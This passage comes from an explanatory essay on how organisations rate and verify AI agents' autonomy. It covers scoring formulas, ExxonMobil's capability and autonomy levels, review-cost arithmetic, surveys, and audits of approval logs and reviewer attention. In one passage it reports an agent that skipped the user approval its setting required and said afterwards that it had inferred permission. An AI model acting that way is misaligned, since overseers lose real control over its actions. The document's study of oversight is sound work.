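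Another option is to use the highest rating on any dimension as the overall level. This is cautious and avoids weights. But X and Y each have a 5 on at least one dimension, so they tie with each other and with an agent that has a 5 on every dimension. If the four ratings are independent and each level is equally likely, 59 per cent of agents would be at Level 5. Companies would also get little credit for making an agent safer. If X's owner cut its overnight runs to ten minutes, X would stay at Level 5 because it would still be unsupervised. The rule could work as a first screen to find agents that need a closer look, but it is too blunt for deciding how much scrutiny each of them gets.

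The remaining reply is to treat levels as kinds instead of ranks, much as SAE does when it calls its levels nominal. X might be an "unattended calculator" and Y a "supervised payments assistant", without having to be ranked against each other. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* has one such category, a status called U for agents without a profile. U is outside the five tiers, and a firm that finds a U agent has to fix the problem, suspend the agent's work or formally accept a high risk.

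Sorting agents into kinds rather than levels would give buyers and sellers a shared vocabulary, and a law could attach duties to particular kinds by name. But rules could no longer refer to "Level 3 and above" or require more scrutiny for more autonomy in general, so a reviewer would have to decide from scratch how closely to examine each new kind of agent. Someone would also have to choose the kinds. Four dimensions with five ratings each produce 625 combinations, so a usable list would have to ignore most of the differences between them, and people would disagree about which ones to ignore.

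### A published scoring formula

A company that wants a ranking anyway can calculate one. Narayanan and Nagaraj publish a formula for financial firms that combines an agent's autonomy with its potential impact:

R = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool score

Impact runs from 1 to 10 and measures the most harm that a wrong output could cause. Autonomy runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. The tool score adds up the weights of the agent's tools. A tool that reads internal data counts for 0.5, one that reads external data for 1, one that makes reversible changes for 2.5, and one that makes irreversible changes for 5. The total cannot exceed 20.

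The highest possible score is 38. An agent that scores at least 28.5 (75 per cent) goes into Tier 1 and gets the strictest checks. An agent that scores at least 15.2 (40 per cent) but less than 28.5 goes into Tier 2, and the rest go into Tier 3.

Multiplying impact by autonomy, unlike taking a weighted average, reflects the fact that supervision matters more when mistakes are more serious. Raising autonomy from 1 to 5 adds 2.4 points for an agent with an impact of 1 and 24 points for one with an impact of 10.

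The cap on the tool score also keeps an agent from ranking too high just because it has many tools. One of the 17 agents in Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation searches logs and documents with 60 read-only tools. If the formula simply added the tool weights to the product of impact and autonomy, this harmless agent would score 32, ahead of three Tier 2 agents, including one that estimates the value of collateral. With the cap and the weights, it scores 9.2 and stays in Tier 3.

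The choice of weights still affects the results. The table shows four of the simulated agents with the published weights and with the two weights swapped. The tier boundaries stay at 75 and 40 per cent of the highest possible score, which falls from 38 to 32 after the swap.

| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tool score | Published weights (0.6, 0.4) | Swapped weights (0.4, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
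| Trade execution | 10 | 5 | 13 | 35.2 (Tier 1) | 27.8 (Tier 1) |
| Capital reporting | 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 29.0 (Tier 1) | 23.5 (Tier 2) |
| Collateral valuation | 7 | 3 | 8 | 15.8 (Tier 2) | 13.2 (Tier 2) |
| Log and document search | 2 | 1 | 20 | 9.2 (Tier 3) | 12.8 (Tier 2) |

After the swap, the capital reporting agent, which has the highest possible impact, shares a tier with a search tool. Few people would defend that result, which is partly why the published weights look better. But reviewers are then judging the weights by whether the ranking looks right, so the formula depends on the judgement it was supposed to replace.

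The 60-to-40 weighting also understates how much impact and autonomy can affect the total score. Their product can reach 50, while the tool score can reach only 20. After weighting, the product can contribute up to 30 points and the tool score up to 8, a ratio of about 80 to 20.

Multiplying the ratings also requires a strong assumption, that the ratios between autonomy levels match the ratios between their risks. Moving an agent from autonomy 1 to 2 doubles the product, while moving it from 4 to 5 adds only a quarter. At autonomy 2, actions go ahead after a delay unless a person intervenes. The definitions don't imply that replacing approval with this timed veto doubles the risk, and the increase might be much larger if the person is asleep during the delay.

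The formula also counts human involvement twice. Narayanan and Nagaraj reserve an impact of 10 for agents that can, for example, write directly to a trading system "with no human-in-the-loop confirmation". Adding a person who approves every trade would therefore lower both the impact rating and the autonomy rating. A firm could avoid this by rating impact as if nobody were supervising the agent.

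The tool score has a similar weakness. Forty read-only internal tools reach the cap of 20, and so do four tools that can make irreversible payments, so the document search agent has a higher tool score than the agent that executes trades. Narayanan and Nagaraj say they have proved that a large number of tools can never raise an agent's tier by itself, but they show only that the tool score cannot lift an agent out of Tier 3 if impact and autonomy contribute almost nothing. Tools can still move a borderline agent into a higher tier. The collateral valuation agent gets 12.6 points from impact and autonomy, which would put it in Tier 3, but its tools raise its total to 15.8, which puts it in Tier 2.

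Narayanan and Nagaraj chose the cap for their simulation and expect a real firm to set it from operational data. A bank could set the weights the same way. Even imperfect weights would help, because reviewers would treat every agent alike and would have to argue about the weights openly. But the weights would reflect that bank's losses and priorities, so a hospital using the same procedure would probably arrive at different ones and could put the same agent in a different tier.

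## Why do organisations give similar agents different amounts of autonomy?

Two banks that score an agent with the same formula might still let it do different things, for four main reasons. An error can do more damage in one organisation than in another. Organisations also differ in how much loss they accept, in what laws and contracts require of them, and in their habits of trust and authority. Several of these causes often act at once, so an outsider may not be able to tell which of them explains a given restriction.

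### How ExxonMobil sets an agent's level

In July 2026, Zheng and colleagues described in unusual detail how ExxonMobil decides how much autonomy to give an agent. The company rates capability from C1 to C5 and allowed autonomy from A1 to A5.

| Level | Capability (C) | Allowed autonomy (A) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives a result when a person calls it, like an image-recognition model | Does a single, local task when a person calls it ("hands on") |
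| 2 | Reasons well enough to help people decide, for example by forecasting | Gives advice, while people take every action ("instructions on") |
| 3 | Plans and uses tools to complete a task that a person has defined | Carries out a workflow under supervision ("eyes on") |
| 4 | Works out and completes the steps towards a goal | Pursues a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving individual steps ("mind on") |
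| 5 | Could run an entire operation by itself | Makes decisions within policies that people set beforehand ("mind off") |

An agent's capability limits its autonomy, so a C3 agent can have A3 at most. Reviewers then look for a level within that limit where the risk is acceptable, considering how much harm the agent could do, whether anyone could reverse the harm, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist.

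Zheng and colleagues don't define how much risk is acceptable. ExxonMobil decides this using the questionnaires and trained advisers it already used for other AI systems, and Zheng and colleagues suggest that readers use their own companies' risk assessments. Two companies could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still allow the same agent different levels of autonomy.

Zheng and colleagues describe two systems whose autonomy ExxonMobil holds one level below their capability. The first repairs gaps in drilling data. When a user asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one agent find the gap, another read the job logs for the cause, and another run the repair. Each agent is only C3, but together they plan and complete a chain of steps towards a goal, so the whole system is C4.

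ExxonMobil allows this system A3 autonomy, with a person approving the consequential actions. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt other systems, introduce errors that nobody notices, or waste a lot of computing power. Zheng and colleagues consider A3 safe enough because people can check the output against known data, each agent reasons in only a few steps, and the repairs are reversible.

The other system helps oil-field engineers, who have to review about 20,000 field reports a year, including job logs, inspection records and equipment drawings. It passes each question to a specialist agent that might search old reports, read a drawing or calculate the right size for a piece of equipment. ExxonMobil rates it C3 because it uses only one specialist per question and doesn't plan a series of tasks.

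This system has only A2, so it makes recommendations and the engineers decide. The engineers often have no independent answer to check its work against, and interpreting the reports can depend on experience that nobody has written down. Mistakes, such as installing equipment of the wrong size down a well, are also hard to reverse.

The two systems have similar designs and belong to the same company, but one acts and the other only advises. The difference depends mostly on whether people can check the work and whether they can undo it. PostHog asks the same two questions about each task.

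But these facts don't fully determine the level of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues think the data system could also run at A2, where it would recommend repairs and people would carry them out. A company might start at A2 and move up to A3 as it gets better at reversing repairs and more confident in the system. Zheng and colleagues rule out A4 because ExxonMobil isn't prepared to delegate that much on a platform its production depends on, however capable the agent is. Another company might be willing to delegate that much to the same system.

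ExxonMobil chose both examples, and Zheng and colleagues don't report either system's error rate or what happened when anyone tried a higher level of autonomy. The cases are good evidence of how the company reasons, but they can't show that it chose the right levels.

### What an error costs

A simple calculation shows how much the possible damage matters. Suppose an agent gets 1 per cent of its actions wrong, and a person can review an action for $4. Assume for now that the reviewer catches every error and can correct it for free. One company uses the agent for small refunds, where an error costs $50. Another uses it to pay suppliers, where an error costs $50,000.

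Over 10,000 refunds, the agent makes about 100 errors, which cost $5,000 in total. Reviewing every refund would cost $40,000, so the company should let the agent issue refunds without review. Over 10,000 supplier payments, the same number of errors costs $5 million, so it is well worth spending $40,000 on review to prevent them.

If *p* is the chance of an error, *L* is what an error costs and *r* is the price of a review, then review is worthwhile when:

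p × L > r

Review breaks even when an error costs $4 ÷ 0.01 = $400. Both companies have the same agent, error rate and review price, so they allow different amounts of autonomy only because an error can do more damage at one company than at the other.

The break-even point also rises when the agent improves. If the error rate fell to 0.1 per cent, the break-even point would be $4,000. A company might then stop reviewing payments where an error costs $1,000, without having become more willing to take risks.

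The calculation assumes that a company cares only about its average cost, but many companies also care about the worst case. Suppose another agent makes one error in every 100,000 actions, and each error costs $100,000. The average loss is $1 per action, so a $4 review of each action costs more than it saves. But a company whose agent takes 10,000 actions a year has nearly a one in ten chance of at least one error in that time. A large bank would hardly notice the loss. The same loss might bankrupt a firm with ten employees, so that firm could sensibly pay for the reviews and give the agent less autonomy.

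### When reviewers make mistakes

Reviewers miss some errors. If a reviewer catches a share *q* of them, review is worthwhile when p × q × L > r. The table gives the average cost per action, including the review and any errors that get through.

| | Error costs $50 | Error costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| No review | $0.50 | $500 |
| Reviewer catches every error | $4.00 | $4 |
| Reviewer catches 90 per cent | $4.05 | $54 |
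| Reviewer catches half | $4.25 | $254 |

In both columns, the best choice is to leave refunds unreviewed and have a person review supplier payments, even if that person misses half of the errors. But even with a reviewer who catches 90 per cent of errors, the company still loses an average of $50 per supplier payment, far more than the $4 cost of the review. If the company can't accept that loss, requiring approval won't help, because a person already approves every payment. It has to improve the reviews, make payments easier to recover, or stop using the agent for supplier payments.

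*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied how much human review 16 AI systems would need on a medical task. Each system read patients' records, answered 750 questions and stated its confidence in each answer. One question, for example, was whether a patient in intensive care had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Answers above a confidence threshold were accepted, and the rest would go to a person. The study chose each system's threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

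They measured reliability as the share of cases that come out right after the system and the reviewers have done their work:

reliability = (share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers) + (share reviewed × accuracy of review)

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 had 70.4 per cent of its answers accepted, and about 84 per cent of those were right. No one reviewed the remaining 29.6 per cent. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90 per cent of them right, which gives an overall reliability of about 86 per cent.

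An organisation's standards affect how much autonomy it gives an agent. With a reliability target of 71 per cent, people would have to review only 0.8 per cent of Claude Opus 5's cases. That share would rise to 22.4 per cent with a target of 76 per cent and 37.9 per cent with a target of 80 per cent, even though the system, the work and the assumed reviewers stay the same. Two hospitals could therefore give the same agent very different amounts of autonomy because one wants nine more cases in every hundred to be correct.

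How much review an agent needs also depends on how well its confidence identifies its mistakes. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate when they worked alone, at 72.8 and 72.5 per cent. To qualify for the 76 per cent target, GPT-5.4 needed review for 39.2 per cent of its cases and Sonnet 5 for only 29.6 per cent, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong. But Qwen-3.7-Plus needed almost twice as much review as MiniMax-M3 at that target, despite having the same accuracy and a better confidence signal, because none of its available thresholds was close to what the target required.

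The results depend heavily on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. When Chatrath and colleagues lowered this assumption from 90 to 80 per cent, the average share of cases needing review, across all the systems and a range of targets, rose from 53.0 to 76.3 per cent. In 311 of the 496 combinations of system and target, every case went to a person.

If its reviewers are worse, an organisation that has to reach a fixed target must send them more cases, as long as they are still better than the agent's least confident answers. An organisation that wants the lowest average cost will instead drop reviews that catch too little to justify their cost. Two organisations could therefore discover the same weakness in their reviewers and change their agents' autonomy in opposite directions.

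Review can even do harm when the agent is very reliable. The payments agent is right 99 per cent of the time. If reviewers decided every payment from scratch and were right 90 per cent of the time, errors would rise tenfold. Reviewers help such an agent only if they leave nearly all of its correct work alone.

### What laws and contracts require

The law sometimes limits how much autonomy an organisation can give an agent. Safin and Balta point out that European law reserves some decisions for people. A government office there may therefore need an official to make a decision even if leaving it to the agent would cost less. An office outside Europe could use the same agent for the same work without that limit.

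A regulator can increase an AI system's autonomy in stages. Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026 that Utah had approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks only a weekly sample.

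The physician's role changes after the 100th patient because the state and the company will have more evidence by then, even if the AI stays the same. The short list also limits the damage from a bad prescription, which probably made the later stages easier to accept. Utah already allows another company's AI to renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions, where a doctor has already decided on the treatment.

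In American banking, by contrast, the federal agencies left generative and agentic AI outside the scope of their main guidance on model risk when they revised it in April 2026. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* treats this as one reason banks and their regulators have no common vocabulary for agents. Banks must still follow lending and payments laws, but the gap probably leaves each bank more room to set its own limits on agents.

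Contracts can also lead an organisation to give similar agents different amounts of autonomy. A software supplier might promise one customer that an engineer will approve every change to the customer's system, and then have to restrict its coding agent for that customer alone. Companies rarely publish their contracts, so there is little public evidence of how common such terms are.

### Software, medicine and finance

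The available figures don't support ranking sectors by how much autonomy they give agents, for example with software at the top and medicine near the bottom. This is mostly because the figures measure different things.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which the news site Decrypt covered in October, says that AI writes most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it. This is compatible with Anthropic's finding that experienced users let Claude Code run with full automatic approval more than 40 per cent of the time. A developer who turns on automatic approval and then corrects the agent halfway through has given it a lot of freedom by Anthropic's measure, but has still steered the change by Google's.

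Each week, the payments company Stripe merges more than 1,300 code changes written by agents, all after human review, according to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. The Singaporean bank DBS has agents that draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees. At BNY, another bank, 20,000 employees are building agents. These numbers show that financial firms use agents widely, but not how freely the agents act.

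Autonomy can vary as much within one bank as between sectors. *Agent Reliability Profiles* illustrates its five tiers with examples from banking. In one, a relationship manager asks a tool to draft an email about a fee, edits the draft and sends it. In another, an agent fills in a loan application and pauses before each change to the bank's systems. In a third, an agent closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades by itself and passes the difficult ones to a person. In the top tier, a fraud system approves or declines card payments within milliseconds, under rules the bank set in advance.

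A person can't approve each of the fraud system's decisions, because the customer is waiting at the till. So the need for speed can force a company to give an agent high autonomy even when errors are fairly costly, and the company then has to limit what the agent can do. A bank can release a card the system blocked by mistake, but it may never recover money wired to the wrong account. *Agent Reliability Profiles* therefore grades actions mainly by reversibility, from reading and drafting up to moving funds and changing who has access to a system.

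The job an agent does is therefore a better guide to its autonomy than the sector it is used in. An agent that drafts documents for a person to check could have much the same autonomy in a bank, a hospital or a software company.

Some of the variation also comes from the products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) rates autonomy by the user's role. It puts chat assistants that wait for the user after each set of actions at Levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 and 5. Users couldn't easily steer two of the five browser agents once the agents had started. An organisation that buys one of these agents accepts its high autonomy too, unless it limits which sites and accounts the agent can reach.

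### Habits of trust and authority

Even people who do the same kind of work with similar agents give them different amounts of autonomy. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 software developers who use coding agents and asked them to rate how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 activities, from 1 (close supervision) to 5 (independent work).

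The autonomy developers gave their agents varied somewhat by activity. About half chose high autonomy (4 or 5) for testing and documentation, compared with 34 per cent for planning and 39 per cent for security and compliance. But differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and differences between activities only 2.1 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent includes measurement error and differences in how individual developers treat particular activities, so these figures don't show that the task hardly matters. The developers were also volunteers who described their own behaviour.

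An earlier survey of 448 Microsoft developers by Choudhuri and colleagues, which Wu and colleagues summarise, found that developers accepted more autonomy if they had more experience with AI and more tolerance for risk. They accepted less for work whose outcome they were responsible for. This suggests that an organisation can change how much its employees delegate by changing who is held responsible.

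Workers in other occupations also seem to want to stay involved. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about their own tasks. In nearly half of the occupations, workers most often preferred an equal partnership with the AI. These preferences concern work that agents might do, and employers don't necessarily follow them.

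Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers grant agents more autonomy. More than half of the answers were requests for firm limits on agents, ways to observe them, or ways to undo their actions. This fits the cost calculation fairly well, since each makes errors less damaging or easier to catch.

Other results from the survey don't fit the idea that people supervise agents according to the possible damage. The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven types of action in the survey. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents also approved more actions this way. Wu and colleagues can't say why. Frequent users might both hear about more problems and get used to clicking "approve", but the link with knowing about problems remained after the researchers adjusted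 for how often and how long people had used agents. Even if an organisation carefully assesses risk when it sets an agent's official level of autonomy, its employees may not supervise the agent accordingly.

Public bodies also have to consider how people see their decisions. Safin and Balta cite research by Diebel and colleagues in which people thought a decision was less fair, and trusted the official less, when the official had delegated it entirely to AI than when the official had taken part. A welfare office might therefore keep a person involved even if the agent made fewer mistakes alone. Its procedures may also lead it to keep a person involved. Safin and Balta note that public-sector oversight usually relies on occasional approvals by separate compliance units, which is very poorly suited to an agent that works continuously across departments.

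There is much less evidence about the effect of national culture. *National Culture and Flight Deck Automation* (Sherman, Helmreich and Merritt, 1997) surveyed airline pilots in many countries and found clear national differences in attitudes to cockpit automation. It is therefore plausible that companies in some countries would delegate to AI agents more readily than similar companies elsewhere. But pilots' attitudes in the 1990s are weak evidence of how companies make decisions about agents today, and countries also differ in their laws, labour costs and experience with AI. To isolate the effect of culture, researchers would need to compare similar organisations that use the same agent for the same job under similar laws.

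Research on organisational culture has the same problem. ExxonMobil's published reasons for not allowing A4 are consistent with either a cautious culture or an accurate view of the damage a corrupted data platform would do.

### Does this variation rule out a universal scale?

None of these four causes prevents organisations from sharing definitions. Suppose a second oil company buys ExxonMobil's drilling-data system and lets it operate at A4. If both companies use the same definitions, an engineer who moves there from ExxonMobil will know immediately that people no longer approve individual repairs. Utah's pilot could likewise pass through three levels of a common scale while the definitions of those levels stayed the same.

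The same level can mean different things when organisations change the definitions to suit themselves. Zheng and colleagues expect some companies to do so, and suggest that one could merge C1 and C2 if it doesn't need to distinguish between its less capable systems. If that company then renumbered its levels, its C2 would be ExxonMobil's C3. Both scales would work inside their own companies, but a supplier to both would have to convert between them.

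The same label already has different meanings. At ExxonMobil, "A3" means that an agent carries out work under supervision. *Agent Reliability Profiles* uses it for a type of action, drafting something for a person. Sahoo and Shenk use it for an agent that changes live systems and delegates subtasks.

People can usually spot that kind of confusion by asking which scale a label comes from, but it is harder to notice when an ordinary word like "approve" has several meanings. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where AI agents help scientists run large computing jobs, with three settings called assist, approve and autopilot. Under "approve", the agent can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but it has to ask before it submits a job or changes files elsewhere in the user's home directory. This is sensible, because frequent requests about minor edits would be tiresome,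 but a scientist would be wrong to assume that "approve" means a person approves every change.

An AI model sometimes approves an agent's actions in place of a person. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026, including Claude, which has a setting called "Needs approval". With that setting on, Claude sometimes had an AI model review an action and let it through without telling the user. In one case it created a draft email, and when the researchers asked why it hadn't sought approval, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Little was at stake because a draft email is easy to delete, but a company that requires a person to approve every action would have broken its own policy without knowing it.

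*Agent Reliability Profiles* defines approval more strictly, counting it only if the records show that reviewers really consider what they approve. A company could therefore truthfully describe an agent as "working with approval" whether a person studies every action, a person clicks a button for some of them, or another AI model does the checking. If a universal scale didn't define "approval", organisations would appear to agree on a level while describing very different arrangements.

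Wu and colleagues originally planned to use Feng and colleagues' five user roles in their survey, but people in the pilot found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers replaced them with a simple rating from 1 to 5, which is easier to answer but leaves each developer to decide what a 3 means. Some of the variation they found between developers may therefore come from how people use the numbers, since two developers who supervise their agents in the same way could give different ratings.

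Because "consequential" is vague, organisations with different risk tolerances can also interpret the same level definitions differently. Suppose two companies use the same agent, and both require a person to approve any payment over $1,000. A large company might regard smaller payments as trivial and report that a person approves every consequential action. A small company might regard a $600 payment as consequential and report that the agent makes some consequential payments alone. They would put the agent at different levels, although its permissions and supervision are identical. The description "a person approves every payment over $1,000" would mean the same at both companies, even if they disagreed about whether $1,000 is the right limit.

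## Can an outsider check an agent's level?

Suppose an insurer covers a company's losses from its payments agent, on condition that a person approves every payment. The agent sends $200,000 to the wrong supplier. According to the log, a clerk approved the payment two seconds after it appeared on screen. The company had set the agent to wait for approval, so what it told the insurer was true. But the insurer had set the premium on the assumption that someone would read each payment before approving it.

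A company that uses levels only internally can sort out such problems with its own staff. Buyers, insurers and regulators have to rely on what they are told by others, who often gain from a favourable label. SAE avoids this difficulty for cars by treating levels as assigned rather than measured. That works as long as a level only has to describe the manufacturer's intention, but an insurer needs to know how the agent runs in practice.

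### Declared and actual autonomy

A level based on an agent's default settings can be wrong for many of its users. Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off, and that about 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for typed system commands.

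Public documents often don't show an agent's exact level either. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* rated 30 agents from published material, and from demos where available, without testing how the agents behaved. It used Feng's five user roles, and Feng was one of the researchers, but it often had to give a range, such as Levels 2 to 4 for OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. The researchers asked the developers to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

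One of their cases, HubSpot's Breeze agents, shows why a developer may be unable to give a single answer. The agents require approval by default, but a customer can set one to start automatically and work in the background without approval. HubSpot can't foresee every use its customers will find, and the customers can't inspect the underlying model, so neither alone knows everything that determines the agent's level.

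### Reading the code

An assessor who doesn't want to depend on a company's description can read the agent's code. Cihon and colleagues tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. Three raters scored each application on five attributes, with three possible ratings per attribute. The last column of the table gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which works like Cohen's kappa but allows more than two raters.

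| Attribute | Lowest autonomy | Highest autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Reaches both the internet and the machine it runs on | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Developers fix in advance how agents interact | Agents interact without limit | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
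| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Much of the work is finding particular settings, such as AutoGen's "human_input_mode", which can be "always", "terminate" or "never". With "always", the agent asks for input after every step. With "never", it doesn't wait for anyone once it has started. The raters concluded that seven of the ten applications never consult the user.

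This method takes few resources, and the agent can't do any harm during the test because nobody runs it. The agreement of 0.65 on human involvement is fairly encouraging for scales based on the user's role. The raters agreed least about actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that AutoGen's settings don't cover.

But a setting can be misleading. An agent set to "always" may carry on after a delay even though nobody has answered, if its developer has also given it an automatic reply. A person's presence in one part of a system may also reveal little about the rest. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, in which one agent consults a person and the others work without one. Yet GraphRAG got the lowest autonomy rating for human involvement and Dream Team the highest, perhaps because the person supplies the main input in GraphRAG and is only a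 fallback in Dream Team. A buyer who saw only the ratings would think the two arrangements were opposites.

Code inspection also misses what happens only when the agent runs, such as how it adjusts to a user's replies or how its actions change its surroundings. The assessor also needs access to the code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that 23 of its 30 agents were fully closed-source, so an outsider would usually need the developer's permission to inspect the code.

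### Testing an agent with a person on standby

Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how an agent and its user interact. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* they sketch an alternative called assisted evaluation, in which the agent attempts a set of tasks while a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI agent. The assessor first chooses a pass mark, *T*, and then runs the tasks in rounds:

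1. The user gives no help. If the agent reaches *T*, it is at Level 5.
2. If it fails, the user may approve or reject its actions, as at Level 4.
3. If it still fails, the user may also give feedback and preferences, as at Level 3.
4. The user becomes more involved in each further round until the agent reaches *T*.

The user keeps a log of the help given, and the assessor compares the log with the definitions to choose a level. It can take five rounds to establish that an agent is at Level 1. To save money, an assessor can start at the level that seems most likely and move up or down from there.

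The trouble is that this procedure finds the *least* help with which an agent can pass, and that depends heavily on how capable it is. Suppose an agent completes 70 per cent of the tasks alone, 80 per cent with approvals and 90 per cent with feedback as well. Its level then depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Round in which the agent passes | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 65 per cent | No help | 5 |
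| 75 per cent | Approvals | 4 |
| 85 per cent | Approvals and feedback | 3 |

If the developer now swaps in a better model that completes 90 per cent of the tasks alone, the agent is at Level 5 under all three pass marks, although nobody has changed when it consults its user. Harder tasks would also lower its level. Feng and colleagues' central claim is that a developer can choose an agent's autonomy while its capability stays fixed, so a test whose result changes with capability doesn't measure what they set out to measure. Lassiter and Bent find that most evaluations of agent autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, and assisted evaluation, which was supposed to be different, still partly measures capability.

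The test fails most clearly for a poorly performing agent at Level 5, the top of the scale. By definition, such an agent gives its user no way to help. If it can't reach the pass mark alone, the later rounds can't improve its result, and the test never assigns it a level.

The test detects autonomy limits that software enforces. If the harness blocks every action until someone approves it, the agent will fail the first round however good its model is. But the test misses softer limits. An agent that normally asks for its user's preferences, but makes its own choice if nobody replies, could pass without help and get Level 5, even though it would consult its users constantly in normal use.

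Feng and colleagues also write that an evaluation should measure the involvement an agent *requests*, which is a better basis for the test. The standby user would answer every request, and the assessor would count the requests and sort them by type, such as approvals and questions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) takes a similar approach to agents that follow a security policy. It counts the actions that the policy would refer to a person, and separately measures how many tasks the agent completes within a given number of approvals. With unlimited approvals, the completion rate measures only the ability to solve tasks. A stricter policy would produce more referrals from the same model, as it should if autonomy is a design choice.

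That count assumes the user says yes every time. To establish that an agent stays at Level 3 or below, an assessor would also have to see what it does when the user says no or doesn't answer.

### Records of real use

A test shows how an agent behaves with a helpful assessor, but the people who use it at work may act quite differently from the assessor. Records of approvals, edits, rejections and interruptions measure actual autonomy more directly. Between August and December 2025, for instance, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Whether the staff trusted the agent more or it needed less correction, it was working with less human involvement.

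The records are hard to get. Anthropic can follow whole sessions in its own product, but when other companies build agents on its models, it receives separate requests that it can't reliably join into sessions. It estimated that 73 per cent of these agents' actions had some human involvement. That figure could be too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes found involvement where there was none, or too low, because some customers may have people review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

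The deployer, whose claim needs checking, is usually the only party with a nearly full record. An insurer or regulator would therefore need the right to inspect the logs, or an independent assessor with that right.

### Does anybody read the approvals?

Even a complete log may not show whether a person was paying attention. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission, which could reflect either careless reviewers or harmless requests. They reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, so they seem to consider some requests. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because it is dangerous.

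To find out how well people review individual commands, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, so it had an interest in human reviewers doing badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own company's systems. But even reviewers who caught three or four times as many dangerous commands would miss about half of them.

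A high rejection rate isn't proof of careful review either. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are wrong. One reviewer rejects exactly those ten. Another rejects ten times as many at random, which stops about one of the wrong proposals and 99 good ones. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), a study of rules that people write to control their agents, avoids this problem by reporting both the share of overreaching actions blocked and the share of required actions completed. The first reviewer would score 100 per cent on both measures, and the second about 10 and 90 per cent.

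*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft from the autumn of 2026, makes this kind of evidence part of the level itself. At its tier T2, a person approves every material action. If a bank's logs show that reviewers accept everything by reflex, the agent is at T3, whatever its settings say. The evidence for T2 includes:

- how long reviewers take
- how often they edit or reject a proposal
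- whether the screen shows them what the action will affect
- how well they did in a sample of past reviews
- whether they notice planted errors, which software stops before any harm is done

The rule gives banks a reason to care about the quality of review, since a signature alone no longer qualifies an agent for the lower tier. But T3 is a slightly odd tier for an agent whose reviewer has stopped reading its requests. A proper T3 agent works alone and asks for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A badly supervised T2 agent asks about everything, so its reviewer can't tell the important requests from the routine ones. That agent could well be more dangerous than one designed for T3.

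The draft also doesn't set any thresholds. It leaves open which patterns in a log show careful review, and whether planted errors predict how people will respond to unusual cases in real work. Testing a reviewer can take too long. To be 95 per cent confident that a reviewer catches more than 90 per cent of errors, an assessor needs to see the reviewer catch 29 planted errors in a row, because 0.9^29 is just under 5 per cent. If one proposal in 100 contains a planted error and the reviewer handles 20 proposals a day, that takes 145 working days, but the draft's example profiles are valid for a month at most. A bank can get an answer sooner by pooling results from several reviewers or planting more errors, though seeing many planted errors may make reviewers more careful than usual.

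Banks can back their claims with different amounts of evidence. They can assert a profile from their own documents, test it themselves, or have a qualified outsider test it. The profile's overall grade is the lowest grade of its four parts, so thorough testing of an agent's permissions doesn't raise the overall grade if nobody tested its reviewers. Even an outsider needs the bank's approval logs, because laboratory tests can't show how the bank's staff behave day to day.

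### How supervision wears down the supervisor

A reviewer who passes these tests may fail them a few months later. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that people get worse at supervising capable agents the longer they do it.

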